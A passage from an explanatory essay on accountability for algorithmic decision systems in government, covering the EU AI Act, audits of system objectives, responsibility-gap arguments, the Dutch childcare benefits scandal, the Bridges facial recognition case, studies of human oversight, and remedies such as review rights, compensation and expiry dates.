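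This would have been useful in the invented city. An official would have had to write down that younger claimants face more checks and that a check can delay someone's rent, and an auditor could later have compared those statements with the records. But the city would be assessing itself, and the Act does not specify which fairness measure to use or how large a gap is acceptable.

Equality bodies, the national institutions that help victims of discrimination, provide some outside scrutiny. Article 77 of the Act lets those that enforce equality law see the documents the Act requires when they need them for their work. If the documents aren't enough to tell whether a system has discriminated, an equality body can ask the market authority to organise a technical test. New York's auditors can't demand this much, but an equality body has to suspect a problem first.

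Delays weaken all this for now. The duties for high-risk systems, including the assessments, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. In 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Equality bodies have had a right to documents since August 2026, but many of the documents they would want don't have to exist until December 2027. Systems that public authorities already use may have until August 2030 to comply.

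### Whether auditors should question the objective

An audit that accepts the system's objective can miss the most important fault, as an audit of the hospital software's cost forecasts would have. McConvey and colleagues raise the same concern about the Ontario college, which counts students who transfer to another institution as unsuccessful, along with those who fail. Every error rate in their study depends on that definition. An auditor allowed to examine only the software's outputs has to accept the definition, even if the students who transfer are doing well and need no help.

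A serious objection to letting auditors go further is that they are unelected. If the city's auditor announced that equal numbers of checks were fairer than equal false positive rates, she would be making policy, and the councillors could reasonably tell her that this was not her job. In Britain, the National Audit Office may examine how economically and effectively a department uses its money, but the statute explicitly gives it no right to question the merits of the department's policy objectives.

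An objective in code is usually someone's attempt to express a policy, and an auditor can test whether the attempt succeeded. Obermeyer and colleagues checked whether the hospital's software found the patients its programme was meant for. They didn't have to decide how much the hospital should spend or on whom. If the hospital had replied that it really wanted to cut costs, its patients would have learned that this was the goal.

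The city's auditor could likewise report that the system meets the two-point limit, that younger claimants still face far more checks, and what the alternative models would cost in missed overpayments. The council would then decide whether to change the objective.

An audit works only if somebody has stated a goal precisely enough to test. Otherwise, the auditor decides a question that the council left open when she picks a measure. Leaving the choice to whoever writes the audit rules doesn't avoid the problem. New York's rules, for example, make auditors compare applicants by sex and race but not by age or disability, and that was a decision about which inequalities matter. An auditor who finds that nobody has made such a decision should be able to report that, and the council should have to respond publicly.

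## Who answers for the result

An auditor can report that a system is missing its goal, but someone still has to answer for the failure. Some argue that nobody can be held responsible once a system has learned for itself how to pursue the goal.

1. A forum can hold someone to account for pursuing a goal only if that person chose the goal and can explain how they pursued it.
2. Nobody in particular chose the goal that a learned system actually pursues. In the invented city, the council chose a sentence, an official chose a two-point limit, an engineer chose the past cases, and a training procedure found the rule.
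3. So nobody can properly answer for what the system does.

If this is right, a city gives up accountability as soon as it delegates, and better audits won't bring it back.

### Control over a machine that learns

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made the best-known case for the middle step in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He argued that we hold people responsible for a machine only if they know enough about how it will behave to control it. The maker of an ordinary machine knows this, and so does an operator who has read the manual. But nobody can fully predict a machine that keeps learning in use, so neither the maker nor the operator has the control that responsibility requires. Matthias thought society had to either stop using such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not fill.

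Many public systems don't fit his description, because engineers train them once and then leave them alone. Even when a system does keep learning, officials can foresee the kinds of mistake it might make, if not each one. Whoever puts an unpredictable machine in charge of benefit checks can be asked to defend that decision. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that any gap in responsibility will depend on the duties people assign to each other as they adopt a technology, not on the technology alone.

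Matthias's condition also suits blame better than accountability. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci separated the two in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021). It would be unfair to blame a minister for a letter she never saw, but parliament can still make her explain it and question her about policies her predecessor chose. So the first step of the argument requires too much. A forum needs somebody whose office includes a duty to explain, and an explanation for that person to give, even if someone else chose the goal.

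The second of these is harder to provide. If the city gives the job to a language model, neither the city nor the developer may be able to say how much weight the model gives to fairness. The argument is strongest in this case, but a forum can still ask why officials used a model they couldn't explain.

### Too many people, or the wrong one

In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to holding people accountable for harm involving computers. The first is that when many people contribute to a harm, each can blame somebody else. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. There were faults in its software, its safety design and the manufacturer's response to complaints. The other barriers are that people treat bugs as inevitable, that they blame the computer, and that companies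 claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it.

Several people may still each be partly responsible, but they are hard to identify. Nissenbaum proposed strict liability, under which producers pay for harm whether or not anyone proves negligence. This would give producers a reason to prevent harm. But a company can pay without explaining anything, and strict liability works less well for a gap between groups, where it may be impossible to say which individuals the system harmed.

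A forum can also be too quick to find someone to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compared human operators to the part of a car that crumples in a crash. The operator absorbs the blame and protects the system's makers, despite having little control over the system. In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

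The driver was at fault, however. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and they also criticised Uber's safety procedures and its failure to guard against bored operators. Elish warns that a forum may stop looking once it has found an operator to blame, not that operators are innocent. In a benefits office, the equivalent of the safety driver is a caseworker who has a few minutes to approve each flag.

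### Examining an objective instead of a mind

The best reply to the whole argument compares the system with the official it replaces. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argued in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that discrimination by people is hard to prove because nobody can inspect a mind. An employer who rejects a woman can give a respectable reason and may believe it. Whoever builds a predictive algorithm has to specify what it should predict, which cases it should learn from and which facts it may consider. An investigator with records of those choices can change one, retrain the model and see how much of a disparity disappears.

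The researchers who studied the hospital software ran this kind of experiment by changing only what their models predicted, which they could not have done with a doctor. Amsterdam learned about its caseworkers' biases only by testing the caseworkers as it had tested its model.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and their co-authors argue that algorithms are open to inspection only if regulation makes organisations keep the evidence. The city would have to store the training data, the objective, the features it considered and every version of the model. A court or auditor would need the right to run experiments on the model, and the money to hire someone who knows how. A city that rents a language model would not meet most of these requirements. Even complete records would show what officials asked for but not why, so somebody would still have to question the officials.

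### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A bureaucracy of human officials can also pursue a goal that nobody will take responsibility for. The Dutch tax administration paid parents a childcare allowance and reclaimed it if it found mistakes. Under its "all or nothing" approach, a missing signature or an unpaid part of the parent's own contribution could cost a family the whole year's allowance, according to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of an inquiry by the Dutch House of Representatives.

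Suppose childcare costs €13,000 a year and the allowance is €12,000. The parent owes the remaining €1,000 but pays only €800. The administration would demand all €12,000 back, normally in 24 monthly instalments of €500. If it had scaled the allowance to the costs actually paid, the debt would have been about €185. The allowance was largest for parents on the lowest incomes, so they generally faced the largest demands. Officials refused a repayment plan suited to the family's means if they suspected malice or gross negligence, and they rejected about two-thirds of requests on this ground.

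An algorithm trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications helped to choose whom to check. It used several dozen indicators and passed suspect applications to staff for manual checks. The Dutch data protection authority found that the algorithm's use of nationality was discriminatory from at least March 2016 to October 2018. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) goes further, arguing that racial profiling was part of the system's design.

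*How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (O'Sullivan, 2026) calls the scandal a prime example of a statistical model instructed to recover as much money as possible but not to protect due process. That description fits the administration better than the model. The administration received €25 million for extra checks on the understanding that it would recoup the sum each year by reducing incorrect awards. People wrote that repayment rule, and people also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected a childcare agency of fraud.

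Mistakes led to ruin because every route for correcting them failed. In 2004 the government's legal advisers on the Council of State recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet refused, in effect because the benefits service had to run like a machine. In 2009 the state's lawyer said officials could reduce an allowance instead of cancelling it, and should look at each case individually. He called the stricter approach no more than arguable, but the administration chose it. The document the inquiry cites does not make clear who took that decision.

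Parents who objected waited a long time, and the reviewers were not independent of the first assessor. Those who went to court lost, because the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted the approach until October 2019. Officials then cited its rulings as proof that the law left them no choice. The judges' own evaluation later found "legal tunnel vision", according to the NL Times article *Courts failed to protect victims in childcare allowance scandal, judges say*.

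Ministers could have acted in late 2014, when tax officials proposed reclaiming only the unpaid contribution. Officials at the social affairs ministry disagreed, and neither minister pursued the proposal. The inquiry concluded that no leading politician or official took responsibility for the affair. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

This is much closer to Nissenbaum's problem than to Matthias's. A parent could read the repayment rule, and forums existed at every level, from the objections office to parliament, but they deferred to each other. A city that promises a right of appeal against its model should therefore check that whoever hears the appeal can change the rule or at least refuse to apply it.

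### An equality duty that police could not leave to a vendor

O'Sullivan also complains that people rarely see the score that disqualified them, so the burden of proof falls on those with the least information. In Britain, the Court of Appeal moved that burden in *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales* (2020). South Wales Police had used live facial recognition at public events to compare passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people and others. The force scanned around 500,000 faces, according to the court's press summary. Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who had been near the cameras twice, sued.

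Public bodies in Britain must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The police had no evidence that their software was biased, and a lower court thought this was enough to meet the duty. The appeal judges said this put "the cart before the horse", because the duty exists to make public bodies find out whether there is bias.

One of the police's three answers was that two people, including an officer, had to agree before anyone acted on a match. The judges replied that people also make mistakes, and that checking matches would not tell the police whether the software was biased.

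They also offered an officer's statistics on 290 alerts. Of the 188 alerts for men, 124 were false, and of the 102 for women, 84 were. The officer saw no bias, but he could not work out false positive rates, which depend on how many men and women passed the cameras, because the system had deleted the data on everyone who didn't trigger an alert. Suppose 250,000 people passed. If half were women, the system wrongly flagged about 10 men and 7 women in every 10,000. If only a fifth were women, it wrongly flagged about 6 men and 17 women in every 10,000.

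The software company's witness said that its training data had roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and covered many ethnicities, but would not release the details because they were commercially sensitive. The judges accepted that this secrecy might be understandable, but said it did not enable the police to discharge their "non-delegable" duty.

The Court of Appeal held the police accountable for failing to investigate, without having to work out who at the company had chosen the training data. So a forum can hold someone accountable even when it cannot trace the origins of a system's behaviour, provided the law gives somebody a duty to investigate.

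Bridges won only a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully, on equality and some privacy grounds, and both sides agreed that he needed no other remedy. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory tested the software for the police and found no significant racial difference in false matches at stricter settings, but more false matches for Black people at a looser one. South Wales Police went back to using it. That is a reasonable outcome for a duty to investigate, though it would disappoint anyone who wanted the court to end facial recognition.

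Courts elsewhere have reasoned similarly. Maxwell and Tomlinson (2020), in *Proving algorithmic discrimination in government decision-making*, compare Bridges with two other cases. Canada's Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that prison authorities had to check whether their risk tests worked for Indigenous prisoners. In a case about SyRI, the Dutch government's system for detecting benefit fraud, a court in The Hague counted the government's secrecy about the system against it. In each case the person suing had to show a credible risk that the tool discriminated, but did not have to prove that it did. Maxwell and Tomlinson add that it is less clear what courts would require for a new kind of algorithm with no record of bias.

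### Whether human reviewers catch the mistakes

The police's first answer was that a person checks the machine, which is also the answer governments give most often. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight. He concluded that people are mostly unable to do what these policies expect, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems.

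Later experiments mostly support him. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran one in 2025 with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues reported a study of 457 American clinicians, who got 73% of diagnoses right when working alone. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of an X-ray that had influenced it, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two declines could have been due to chance.

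Deference to machines is only part of the explanation. In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found that people followed an algorithm no more than they followed a human expert. In one experiment, members of the public were more willing to accept advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. Civil servants did not show this pattern in the last experiment, which took place shortly after the childcare scandal. The researchers suspect the scandal had made officials more careful.

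There is also good evidence from real work that human oversight can help. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. A technical fault once produced wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues estimated in 2022 that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20-point gap between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated. The staff's decisions reduced the gap to 9 points.

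These staff heard the caller's account, could look up the family's records themselves, and had the authority to disagree. Many reviewers lack these advantages, and a caseworker who sees only a score and a deadline has none of them. Green would require an agency to show that its own form of oversight works before it adopts a system, and then to put the proposal to public review. The invented city could test its oversight with little effort by adding some deliberately wrong flags to a trial and counting how many the caseworkers reject.

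Even capable reviewers see individual outputs only after the objective has been set. In *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, Santoro (2026) calls it an "oversight fallacy" to attach accountability to those outputs when the important choices were made earlier, in the objective. A caseworker can cancel a wrongful check, but she can't change the two-point limit, and her approval of a check should not count as consent to that limit.

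### Comparing the remedies

A remedy's effect depends on whether the mistake concerns one person or a pattern. The table applies five remedies to two cases, a parent who forgot a signature and a model that flags one nationality too often.

| Remedy | The forgotten signature | The biased model |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Tell the parent what is missing | Describe one case, so the pattern stays hidden |
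| Correction | Works if officials accept a late signature | Does nothing if the records are accurate |
| Human review with power to override | Works if the reviewer may depart from the rule | Helps the people who ask for it |
| Compensation | Returns the money, perhaps years later | Requires proof of who suffered |
| Expiry date | Comes too late for this parent | Makes officials defend the model or lose it |

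European law is strongest on requiring reasons for decisions. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when a decision based on the system's output significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. It is unclear how far people can use this right before December 2027, when the postponed duties for many high-risk systems begin.

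Data protection law already gives a similar right where a decision is fully automated. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the case of a customer in Austria who was denied a phone contract worth €10 a month after failing an automated credit check. It said the credit company had to explain how it had actually used the customer's data, in terms the customer could understand, and that a formula alone was not enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a court or regulator, which decides what the customer may see.

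A 2026 Colorado law replaced a broader duty to prevent discrimination with requirements for reasons, correction and review. From January 2027, a business that uses an automated system in an important decision must give notice beforehand. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's part in it. The person can ask for the system's name, version and developer and the kinds of data it used, and can correct wrong facts but not "opinions, predictions, scores".

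They can also ask for a human review, which the law defines with unusual care. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision, must look at the underlying evidence, and must not default to the system's output. That answers several of Green's criticisms. But a business has to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", and the review may also come too late. Interim rules from October 2026 would allow 45 days for it, according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026). Somebody else would be living in the flat by the time a rejected tenant had waited what could be 30 days for the description and 45 more for the review.

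The law leaves large gaps. It exempts most health-care providers from these duties. It also excludes technologies used for fraud prevention, so it might not cover a model like the Dutch one. Businesses must keep records for three years to show that they complied, but the law doesn't require them to keep their training data, which Kleinberg, Ludwig and their co-authors would want kept. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. The legislature gave his department $46,190 and the equivalent of two-fifths of one employee for the first year. In autumn 2026 a federal court order was still preventing him from enforcing the law.

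Its provisions on liability are better. Using an automated system is no defence to a claim of discrimination. Courts must divide fault between the developer and the business that used the system, and neither can use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the other. Dividing fault may leave a claimant with less money. If a court awards $100,000 and finds the developer 30% at fault, but the developer has gone bankrupt, the claimant may get only $70,000, unless some other law makes each defendant liable for the whole amount.

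Large-scale compensation is very hard to administer. About 69,000 people applied to the Dutch scheme, and the government has recognised over 43,000 of them as victims and paid them an average of more than €40,000 each, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). Around 19,000 asked for more to cover losses such as a home or a job, and 3,300 of them had received it by March 2026. The foundation that handles many of these claims settles about 300 a month and needs to reach 675 a month to finish by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

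The scheme has also made the opposite mistake. Sources who worked on the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the government had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). If they are right, that is nearly half of everyone recognised, and paying them €30,000 or more each cost at least €600 million and delayed help for the real victims. Some overpayment was probably unavoidable, because the government had ruined people by demanding perfect paperwork and could hardly demand the same paperwork before compensating them.

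Money can't repair all of the harm either. Courts removed 3,104 children from families caught up in the scandal, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024), though that figure includes any children who would have been removed anyway. Of 722 families who asked for help, 23 had their children back. In November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to one victim's children, according to questions put to the government by van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (*Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, 2026).

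An expiry date stops the system on a set day unless an elected body votes to keep it, so the officials who want it have to make their case again. It works before the harm has accumulated and doesn't depend on a victim complaining. If the Dutch repayment rule had lapsed every three years, ministers would have had to defend it to parliament several times before 2019. Santoro makes a related proposal for thresholds that trigger a review or a temporary shutdown.

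They might well have succeeded, since parliament was demanding tough action on fraud for much of that time. Renewal can also become a habit. The American law that allows warrantless surveillance of foreigners abroad has had an expiry date since 2008, and Congress has repeatedly renewed it, though sometimes with new restrictions. An expiry date is most useful when legislators have evidence to consider before they vote, such as the number of wrongful checks in each group and the number of appeals that succeeded.
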